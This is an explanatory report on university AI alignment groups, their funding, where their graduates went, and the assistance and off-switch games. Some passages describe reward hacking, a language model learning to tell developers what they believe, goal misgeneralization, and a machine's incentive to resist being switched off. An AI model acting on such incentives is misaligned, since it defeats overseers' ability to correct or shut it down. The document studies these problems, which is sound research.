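# Where graduates of university AI alignment groups went, and what research they took with them

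## The university groups and what they taught

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT defines the goal on his home page as AI whose behaviour fits the goals and values of its users and of society. Since about 2016, a handful of university groups have made alignment their stated aim and trained doctoral students in it. Their graduates have gone on to nonprofits, governments, other universities and the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

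### How a doctoral group works

A doctoral research group consists of a professor, the students whose theses the professor supervises, and usually a few postdoctoral researchers, who already hold a doctorate and stay for a year or more. The group has little formal existence. When Sam Bowman announced a new group at New York University in 2022, the post on NYU's site described university labs as "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". Students apply to the department and name the professor they hope to work with. Hadfield-Menell asks applicants to fill in an interest form and typically doesn't meet them outside the standard admissions process.

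The university pays the professor to teach, but much of the money for students, postdocs and equipment comes from grants that the professor has to win from government agencies, foundations or companies. The most important funder in alignment is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes two gifts in October 2017, totalling $1,450,016, for a four-year project. Two Berkeley professors, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, would each give it about a fifth of their time, with help from four graduate students. *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, published by the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, records a larger grant for computing power alone, $2,587,634 over three years from May 2025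 for one Berkeley professor's lab.

A student's thesis topic depends on the supervisor's agenda, the terms of the grant, what nearby students are working on, and the interests the student arrived with. Some grants strongly influence the choice. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $500,000 over four years, partly so that two named doctoral students could explore moving from optimization algorithms to alignment. Fellowships instead fund students to pursue interests they already have. For its 2020 doctoral fellowships, Open Philanthropy chose 10 people from more than 380 applicants, and one criterion was an existing interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Fellows then had what Open Philanthropy calls a "broad mandate" to decide which research was worth doing.

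### The basic terms, with one robot

Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* retells a story from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the best known of the groups. In the story, the children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and a domestic robot sees the family cat as food.

An *aligned* robot would make the dinner the family wants, or say that it can't. One difficulty is that the children and their parents may want different things, and Hadfield-Menell's definition also includes the rest of society.

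A *reward function* is the rule that scores an AI agent's behaviour, and the agent is trained to maximise that score. Suppose the robot's designer awards ten points for each child fed and takes off one point for every minute after seven o'clock. With two children, serving cat casserole at seven scores 20, while ordering groceries that reach the table at 7:40 scores minus 20. The robot therefore cooks the cat. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated reward while failing at what the designer wanted. The designer can add a penalty of a thousand points for cooking cats, but that would not stop the robot from cooking the neighbours' rabbit.

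*Reward learning* means inferring the reward function from what people do, choose or correct, instead of writing it by hand. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers it from behaviour. For example, a robot watches a family buy cat food and pay the vet, assumes that they act roughly in their own interest, and concludes that they value the cat more as a pet than as food. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, which can fail because people are inconsistent. The same behaviour also fits many reward functions. A family that never eats its cat may love the cat or may merely dislike the taste, and a robot that wrongly inferred the second might cook the family's pet rabbit.

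*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, learns a reward from people's comparisons. For example, a robot proposes two dinners and a parent picks one. After many such choices, engineers fit a reward model, a second program that gives higher scores to the kind of dinner the parent picked, and train the robot against those scores. Nobody has to demonstrate good cooking or write down what it is. But the reward model can only reflect what the parent could judge, so a robot that falsely describes its casserole as chicken may win the comparison. In his post for NYU, Bowman warned that a language model fine-tuned with RLHF to be truthful may likewise learn to say whatever its developers believe, if it understands its own situation well enough.

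### The groups

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at UC Berkeley in August 2016 (*UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 29 August 2016). Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, led it with seven colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy provided $5,555,550 over five years and said it wanted more than papers. Before CHAI had trained anyone, the funder expected a center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it, so that more people would end up in the field than otherwise would have.

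The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell had estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* shows a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years.

CHAI's central question was how a machine can serve people's objectives when nobody has written those objectives down correctly. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described this as training machines to understand what a human really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. The first list of possible topics included inverse reinforcement learning from text and video, and goals with partly defined terms, such as "health". The idea most associated with the center is the assistance game, first called cooperative inverse reinforcement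 learning. In this two-player game, a machine serves a human's reward function without knowing what it is, so it may have reason to ask the human before acting.

The agenda later broadened. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) lists assistance games alongside recommender systems, cooperation among several agents, the social effects of AI, and attacks on deep learning systems, including a simple strategy that beat superhuman Go programs. Student researchers published 32 papers in the twelve months to April 2023, and four students finished doctorates. The faculty's interests are broader still. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* includes Emma Pierson, who works on inequality and healthcare. It is therefore hard to infer what someone studied at CHAI from their affiliation alone.

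Jacob Steinhardt's group is also at Berkeley, but in the statistics department. In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years to fund work by the group's students on robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other areas of machine learning, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* gives the main goal as making the conceptual advances needed for machine learning systems to be reliable and aligned with human values. Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* notes that he had earlier worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. The latter is the group's main backer.

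Hadfield-Menell, who earned his doctorate at Berkeley, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships* dates his professorship from 1 July 2021 and describes his research on systems that allow for uncertainty about the objective they are optimizing, which is close to the question CHAI studies. The group studies more broadly how people and AI systems interact, through value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Its funding has included a 2022 early-career fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and $30,000 from Open Philanthropy in September 2024. By 2026, according to Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the work also covered interpreting the internals of AI models.

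David Krueger started a group at Cambridge in about 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 over four years towards its research. Krueger later moved to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that appointed Krueger to an AI chair in 2025, describes the aim in *David Krueger* as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, through outreach and advocacy as well as technical research. The other groups state their aims less starkly. Much of the technical research concerns the ways alignment fails. A 2022 paper covers goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a robot trained only in homes without pets might learn to cook any meat it finds in the house, and training would not expose the mistake even if the reward function were flawless.

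Bowman's NYU Alignment Research Group began in 2022 with about a dozen researchers and part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Its work started from language models rather than robots or games. It focused mainly on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily check themselves. One candidate was debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Another project used sandwiching, in which researchers take on a task they cannot do reliably alone and test whether they can get dependable answers from an unreliable AI that has some of the missing knowledge. Accounts of who leads the group differ. NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren in July, when reporting a $25,000 gift from Microsoft. Bowman's own account is more reliable on this point, and Bowman, now on long-term leave and working at Anthropic, claims to have led the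 group only from 2022 to 2024.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was older than all of these groups, and was a research institute rather than a doctoral laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, the donor behind what became the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls just three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. AI became a main subject around 2011, when a chapter Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk outgrew the book and eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. One of them, Daniel Dewey, later investigated grants for Open Philanthropy, including Krueger's at Cambridge. Sandberg describes the institute's method as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress on it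 was possible, and handing it over to others once it had matured. People could leave with a question to pursue, but there is usually no thesis to compare with their later work.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down* quotes the university calling this a "difficult decision" and dismisses the reply as a "non-statement", so most of the explanation on record comes from the institute itself.

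Open Philanthropy funded work at all five doctoral groups, sometimes at several in a single round. Open Philanthropy lists Bowman and CHAI's co-investigator Michael Wellman among the recipients of its $15,700,072 for alignment projects on deep learning. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Hadfield-Menell and Krueger among them. Because the groups shared a funder, they are poor independent tests of what academic training does. If their graduates resemble one another, that funder's firm views about which people and problems to back could be part of the reason.

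### When research counts as carried

A graduate can take a *question*, a *method* or an *artefact* to a new job. For a student who wrote a thesis on robots that learn a family's wishes by watching it, the question is how a machine should find out what people want when they have not told it, and the method is the algorithm that turns observations into a reward function. An artefact is something other people can use without the student's help, such as a dataset, a benchmark or a piece of code. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI from 2017 to 2023, developed a method called the EPIC distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are. With colleagues, he also released an artefact, *imitation*, a code library for learning from demonstrations.

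Research counts as carried when the later work keeps at least one of these and there is public evidence of the link: the two works share an author, the later one cites the earlier, or the researcher has said where the idea came from. None of this evidence is perfect. A paper that runs its experiments on the older code plainly depends on it, but a citation in a string of twenty may be a courtesy. People also make their own histories sound neater than they were. Questions need the most care, because one as broad as "how do we make AI safe?" would link everyone in the field. A question has to be narrow enough that a competent researcher could have chosen a different one.

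A change of job meets none of these conditions. The student with the thesis on watching families may join a frontier lab and spend three years making training runs cheaper. Ideas also reach companies without any graduate moving. Pieter Abbeel, a founding co-investigator of CHAI, was a research scientist at OpenAI during 2016 and 2017, according to the center, and Bowman was on sabbatical at Anthropic when the NYU group began. Universities also take up ideas from companies. The NYU group's first projects drew on debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, all of which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had proposed in 2018, so an NYU student who later worked on debate at a company would partly be bringing back an idea that began in industry.

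Open Philanthropy chose the ten 2020 fellows partly because they wanted to do the kind of work that company safety teams do. Even if all ten had joined such teams, that would have been unsurprising and would not have been evidence about their supervisors.

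## Where the graduates went

In September 2026, the public alumni list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had 22 people on it. Fifteen had been doctoral students. The other seven were postdocs, staff and one undergraduate, and should be counted separately because CHAI did not supervise their doctorates.

### The count from CHAI's list

The last column gives any job, current or earlier, for which CHAI's page or another source provides a date.

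| Type of employer | Former student | Doctoral years | Job listed in September 2026 | Job with a firm date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind | DeepMind, 2023 |
| Company | Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | – |
| Company | Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI | – |
| Company | Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI | – |
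| Company | Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta | – |
| Company | Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Research scientist, Cruise | Cruise, 2021 |
| Nonprofit | Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR AI | FAR AI, 2023 |
| Nonprofit | Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Head of community, FAR AI | Postdoc at Stanford, 2021 |
| Nonprofit | Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety | – |
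| Nonprofit | Lawrence Chan | Only 2023 given | Technical staff, METR | METR, January 2023 |
| Nonprofit | Daniel Filan | Not given | Research manager, MATS | – |
| University | Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford | Associate professor, 2026 |
| University | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT | MIT, July 2021 |
| University | Jaime Fernandez Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton | – |
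| Own firm | Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Chief executive, Hortus AI | Postdoc at Cornell Tech, 2021 |

Of the 15 graduates on this list, six (40%) work at companies, five (33%) at nonprofits and three (20%) as professors. The remaining one, Gilbert, runs a firm. Nobody works in government. Four of the six at companies are at frontier labs, with two at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. Counting Meta, which also trains large models, would raise the frontier lab total to five, though Milli's group there studies AI and society. Cruise was a self-driving car company until its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 and absorbed it in early 2025.

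The nonprofits all work on AI safety. METR tests what language models can do, and MATS runs a fellowship for people entering the field. FAR AI employs two of the five graduates at nonprofits, including its founder. Russell called it a "research company" in 2023, and counting it as a company would put eight graduates at companies and three at nonprofits.

A larger share of the seven who were not doctoral students went to universities. Two postdocs, Karthika Mohan and Erdem Bıyık, became assistant professors at Oregon State and the University of Southern California. Caroline Jeanmaire, who ran CHAI's partnerships, and George Matheos, the undergraduate, went on to doctorates at Oxford and MIT. Steven Wang, a research engineer, left for a master's degree in Zurich and finished it in 2023. Cody Wild, also a research engineer, is at Google, and Alex Turner, a research fellow, joined Google DeepMind's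 alignment staff. Adding all seven to the 15 would raise the university share from 20% to 36%, but Mohan, Bıyık and Turner had done their doctoral work elsewhere, and Jeanmaire, Matheos and Wang went to universities as students.

### What the list gets wrong

Several graduates are missing from the alumni section, including two of the four recent graduates Russell named in 2023, Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad. By then, Bajcsy had become a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Rashidinejad had taken a postdoc at BAIR, the Berkeley AI research laboratory to which CHAI belongs. CHAI still lists Rashidinejad as a current research fellow. Rashidinejad could still hold the postdoc after more than three years, but the only firm date for it is 2023.

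Scott Emmons, who earned a doctorate under Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, is listed among the affiliates, most of whom are professors. Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer are still listed as students, but BAIR's showcase of 2026 graduates gives Zhu's next employer as OpenAI and Lauffer's as Google DeepMind (BAIR, 2026). Russell co-advised each of them with another professor.

The page lists seven other doctoral students who started in 2019 or 2020. Gleave and Toyer took about six years to finish and Dennis about seven, so some of these students have probably graduated too, and where they went could change every share given here.

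The list may also wrongly include Chan and Filan. CHAI's entries for them still describe their doctorates as in progress, although both have full-time jobs. They may have graduated since, or they may have left without finishing. Including them hardly matters for a study of what people learned in the group, but it matters a good deal for the share of graduates working at nonprofits, since both do.

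CHAI seems to update the job titles in its entries but not the biographies. Gates is listed as head of community at FAR AI, but the biography has Gates starting a Stanford postdoc "this fall". That was the fall of 2021, according to CHAI (2021), which also announced that Gilbert was leaving for a postdoc at Cornell Tech. The entry for Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director, gives a title at Eleos AI Research, but the biography still places Campbell at OpenAI.

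The job titles are therefore the better evidence, but they also go out of date. CHAI's list has Sadigh as an assistant professor, while her own laboratory's page, Stanford ILIAD's *People*, has her as an associate professor. Kurutach's entry still names Cruise, the employer CHAI announced at graduation, more than a year after General Motors absorbed the company. The counts here keep Kurutach under companies because Cruise is the last known employer. CHAI's page is the only source for the listed jobs of ten of the 15 graduates.

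Adding Bajcsy, Rashidinejad, Emmons, Zhu and Lauffer gives 20 people. The next table shows how the shares depend on whom one counts and when.

| Who counts | People | Companies | Nonprofits | Universities | Own firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI's list as it stands | 15 | 6 (40%) | 5 (33%) | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| With the five additions | 20 | 9 (45%) | 5 (25%) | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) | 0 |
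| The same, without Chan and Filan | 18 | 9 (50%) | 3 (17%) | 5 (28%) | 1 (6%) | 0 |
| Earliest known job of the 20 | 20 | 9 (45%) | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row puts four people in different categories. Gates and Gilbert began as university postdocs. Milli's biography also mentions a postdoc, which is counted here as a university job. Fisac did the reverse, working at Waymo, another self-driving car company, before joining Princeton. Universities look more common as first destinations than as current ones.

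The corrections added five graduates, three of whom went to frontier labs. This raises the labs' total from four of 15 graduates (27%) to seven of 20 (35%), with four at Google DeepMind and three at OpenAI.

### How much 20 people can show

Each of the 20 people accounts for five percentage points. If CHAI sends students to companies at a steady underlying rate, and these 20 are a random sample, then nine out of 20 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share of about 26% to 66%. The range is about 11% to 47% for nonprofits and 18% to 57% for frontier labs.

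Even those ranges are too narrow, because the 20 graduates' choices were not independent. For example, Gleave founded FAR AI and Gates later joined it. Students who share an office hear about the same jobs, and having a friend at Google DeepMind can make a student more likely to apply there.

None of the graduates went into government, but this is only weak evidence that graduates rarely do. A group of 20 would include no one in government about 12% of the time if 10% of all graduates went into it, and about 67% of the time if 2% did.

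The dates suggest a change over time. Sadigh and Fisac, the only two who left before 2020, are both professors. Of the 12 who left between 2020 and 2023, going by last known job, four are at companies, four are at nonprofits, three are at universities and one has a firm. All four who left in 2024 or later went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. (Filan and Emmons have no leaving dates.) New nonprofits may have drawn people for a few years before the frontier labs became the main draw. But the latest group is only four people, and the pattern would disappear if three of the seven students who started in 2019 or 2020 turn out to have joined nonprofits or universities.

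### The other groups, and students of students

This count covers CHAI alone. For the groups at MIT, at Cambridge and Mila, and at NYU, and for Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, there are only a few individual moves to add, too few to calculate what share of graduates went where. Two of those moves, Krueger's to Montreal and Bowman's to Anthropic, were by professors rather than graduates. BAIR's 2026 showcase lists advisers for all 37 people in it, and Steinhardt is not one of those advisers.

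Julian Yocum is the only documented student from Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. He took his undergraduate and master's degrees there with Hadfield-Menell as adviser, then started a doctorate in the fall of 2024 at CHAI, where Hadfield-Menell had trained.

Sadigh's group at Stanford offers more to count. It works on robots and other AI agents that interact safely with people, which overlaps with alignment, though alignment is not its stated aim. Stanford ILIAD lists the next position of ten people who completed doctorates there between 2022 and 2026:

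- Two went to Anthropic (Minae Kwon in 2023, Andy Shih in 2024) and one to Google DeepMind (Priya Sundaresan, 2026).
- Three went to robotics employers: Figure AI and the Toyota Research Institute in 2025, and Walden Robotics in 2026.
- Two went into finance, in 2022 and 2023, and one to Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in 2026.
- One became a professor.

Nine of the ten went to companies and none went to a nonprofit. The tenth, Bıyık, became a professor and is also one of CHAI's two postdocs turned professors. Stanford ILIAD lists his next job as the University of Southern California in 2023 and omits the CHAI postdoc in between, so a column headed "next" may leave out a step. By contrast, two of the group's three former postdocs became professors, at UCLA and Virginia Tech, and the third went to Google DeepMind.

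Three of Sadigh's ten doctoral graduates joined frontier labs, about the same proportion as at CHAI, but none joined a safety nonprofit. Perhaps robotics students have good commercial offers and little contact with those nonprofits, though ten people from one laboratory are too few to tell whether this is the reason. The group is also a doubtful test of what CHAI passes on, because Sadigh began her doctorate in 2012, four years before CHAI opened.

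### Compared with other new AI PhDs

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing where new AI PhDs usually go. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the United States and Canada, using the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of university computing departments. Its education chapter reports that the number of new AI PhDs rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, that "the share going to industry has stayed flat", and that "all of the growth has gone to academia".

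Both can't be true. If the total grows and every extra graduate goes to a university, industry's share has to fall. The underlying counts show what happened:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

The number of graduates going to industry rose by only eight, while industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia and six to government. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI gives the shares correctly and argues that they challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. They do weaken that idea, although companies still hired about twice as many new PhDs as universities in 2024.

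A second chart in the chapter shows 62.75% in industry in 2024 instead of 65%, because it includes about 17 graduates whom the first chart leaves out. These graduates were self-employed, unemployed or in some "other" situation.

CHAI's former students left over a longer period, so it is fairer to compare them with all the survey's graduates from 2017 to 2024. Of those 2,357 people, 70% went to industry, 28% to academia and 1.5% to government. The survey records jobs soon after graduation, so the comparison uses the earliest known jobs of the 20 CHAI students. Sixteen of those jobs were at companies or universities, and nine of the 16 (56%) were at companies. That is lower than 70%, but with 16 people the difference could easily be due to chance.

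CHAI stands out more clearly for nonprofits, where four of the 20 graduates started. An exact comparison is impossible because the survey's charts have no nonprofit category, and some of these jobs may be counted under "industry" and others under "other". But less than 4% of the survey's graduates fell outside the three sectors in 2024.

BAIR's 2026 showcase allows a closer comparison because it covers people who studied in the same laboratory and entered the same job market. Of its 37 graduates, 23 gave a next step, or 21 excluding Zhu and Lauffer. Thirteen of the 21 were going to existing companies and four to universities. Of the remaining four, one was combining a role at Amazon with a faculty post at Chicago, and the others were starting something of their own or working with industry on unspecified terms. None of the 21 named a nonprofit. The companies included robotics firms and a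 trading firm, and one person was going to Anthropic and one to xAI.

Differences in when people left make it hard to tell whether an alignment group sends more people to nonprofits than an ordinary AI group does. The CHAI students who chose nonprofits and have known leaving dates all left between 2021 and 2023, and neither of the two CHAI graduates in the 2026 showcase chose one. A BAIR showcase from 2022 would be a better comparison for the students who left in 2021–2023.

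### Compared with the MATS fellowship

People also enter alignment through short fellowships. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with working researchers. Its summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks, with an extension of six to 12 months for about three-quarters of participants. In its call for applications to that program, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It counted 446 fellows so far but did not explain how it calculated the 80%.

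In an earlier survey, in 2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four programs what they were doing, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were in alignment research, with 49% working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems and 29% researching independently. Independent research can be a funded career or something people do between applications, so only about half the respondents clearly had a position in the field. One respondent had been applying for safety positions "for years now" and found short-term grants too stressful.

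The response rate matters even more. If the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and roughly 85 did not reply. About 56 respondents, or 78%, reported alignment work. The true share would be 36% if none of the 85 did such work and 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but 78% is probably too high, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

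Small changes in who was counted changed another of the survey's results. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, then corrected this to 1.4%. It removed two of the original five people because they had not completed any of the four programs, and two others because they had replied too late for the main analysis. Including the late replies would give 4.1%.

A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. In its analysis, MATS warned that the sample was heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The results are also hard to interpret. In the table, 94% of one 18-person cohort are listed at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, so the two categories must overlap, or one is mislabeled. The accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations across cohorts.

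An outside check found a similar share. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants in nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found that around 80% were still in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This method didn't depend on survey responses, but it missed anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who moved on to something else may well have removed it. Clay also had no formal definition of AI safety work, partly relied on AI tools to extract the data, and called the result directional. In reply to a comment, Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

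The 80% figure for MATS is based on what people work on, while the CHAI count is based on who employs them, so the two can only be compared roughly. Eight of CHAI's 20 graduates have jobs that are clearly about AI safety: the five at nonprofits, Hadfield-Menell, who has an alignment group at MIT, Shah on Google DeepMind's safety team, and Toyer on OpenAI's. Emmons and Lauffer, both at Google DeepMind, describe their research as alignment or safety but do not name a team. CHAI's share is 40% without them and 50% with them, well below the MATS figure either way.

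Some of the gap comes from stricter counting here, which excludes Sadigh's and Fisac's work on safe robots. Clay, judging by eye, might have included it. Most MATS respondents were also earlier in their careers, with 80% having no doctorate, and had finished the fellowship at most a couple of years before. Many of CHAI's former students have had longer to move to other topics. And people apply to MATS to get into the field, whereas Kurutach wrote a thesis on learning and planning with models, and Shah spent three years on other computer science before joining CHAI.

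## Assistance games and the graduates who kept working on them

Two of the three professors on CHAI's alumni list, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, still publish on the assistance game, which they worked on as doctoral students at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, in which a digital assistant infers a user's hidden goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment rather than as a second player.

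### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in having a robot learn people's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning and then maximize it. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of an owner who wants coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the *owner's* reward. The second is harder to fix: the method assumes people behave as they would if they were alone. Someone who makes coffee quickly and well does not show the robot where the spare coffee is or explain what to do about a pot left on the heat. A good teacher would do both, even though making the coffee would then take longer.

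In the game, a human and a robot act in the same world and earn the same reward. Its ingredients are:

- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- *T*, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the possible values of a reward parameter θ, which describes what the human wants.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
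- *P*₀, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other chose and earn *R*, but the robot never observes how much it has earned. The best pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, although the game requires neither, because they share the reward and only the human knows what it is.

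Games in which two players hold different information are very hard to solve, and general methods need time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game is easier, because θ is the only information the players don't share. In their proof, a coordinator briefs both players before θ is drawn, telling the human what to do for each possible θ and the robot how to respond to what both can see. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which part of the state is hidden and a single agent acts on its probabilities for the hidden part. If the world has 100 states and θ has 10 possible values, the POMDP has 1,000 states. The robot can also forget the history of play, as long as it tracks the current probability of each θ.

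But with 10 values of θ and three human actions, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible briefings for the human alone at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, reduced the computation by an exponential factor without losing the best solution. Their method relies on the human having full information, but it no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational.

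Real people are not given a plan in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program both the human and the robot to follow a common one. The solution therefore describes what a well-matched human and robot could achieve together, which may be much more than a robot would achieve with an ordinary buyer.

### Why teaching can beat demonstrating

The paper uses an example about office supplies to prove the advantage of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

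A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If this human merely demonstrates, the best move is to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot expects a demonstration and learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, the human raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

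The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) to the pair and making both is worth 51, so making both is better once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446. It stays better until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. A human who only demonstrated would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The example proves that demonstrating can be a mistake, but teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3, averaged over every possible θ.

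A simulation showed the difference between demonstrating and teaching more clearly. A human steers a robot across a grid, and the robot must later find its own way from a random starting point. A human who is only demonstrating drives straight to the most rewarding spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A human who is teaching also visits the other good area. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with both simpler and more complex rewards, the robot did better on all three measures after teaching than after demonstration.

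Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions for which the same route is perfect. Programs played the humans in this experiment, so it shows how people should behave towards such a robot but not whether they would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would start to teach.

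### The off switch

The same four researchers then applied the idea to shutdown. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell had put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a machine would leave its off switch working.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It can throw the box out immediately without asking the family, announce the plan and wait so that the family can switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Throwing out the box is worth +10 to the family if the papers are rubbish and −10 if somebody wanted them. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the papers are rubbish.

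- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot whenever the papers matter.
- Waiting for a human who makes the wrong choice with probability *e* is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Waiting is therefore better than acting when *e* is below 0.4. If the human decided by tossing a coin, *e* would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth only 1. The robot has a reason to respect the switch only because the human's decision carries information about the box, which a shutdown caused by lightning would not.

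The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Acting at once | Waiting for an error-free human | Gain from waiting | Waiting is better while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never better |

In each row, the robot should wait when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses 10*e* by waiting for an imperfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the robot is certain of the reward, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. If the human is rational and the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better than any other option.

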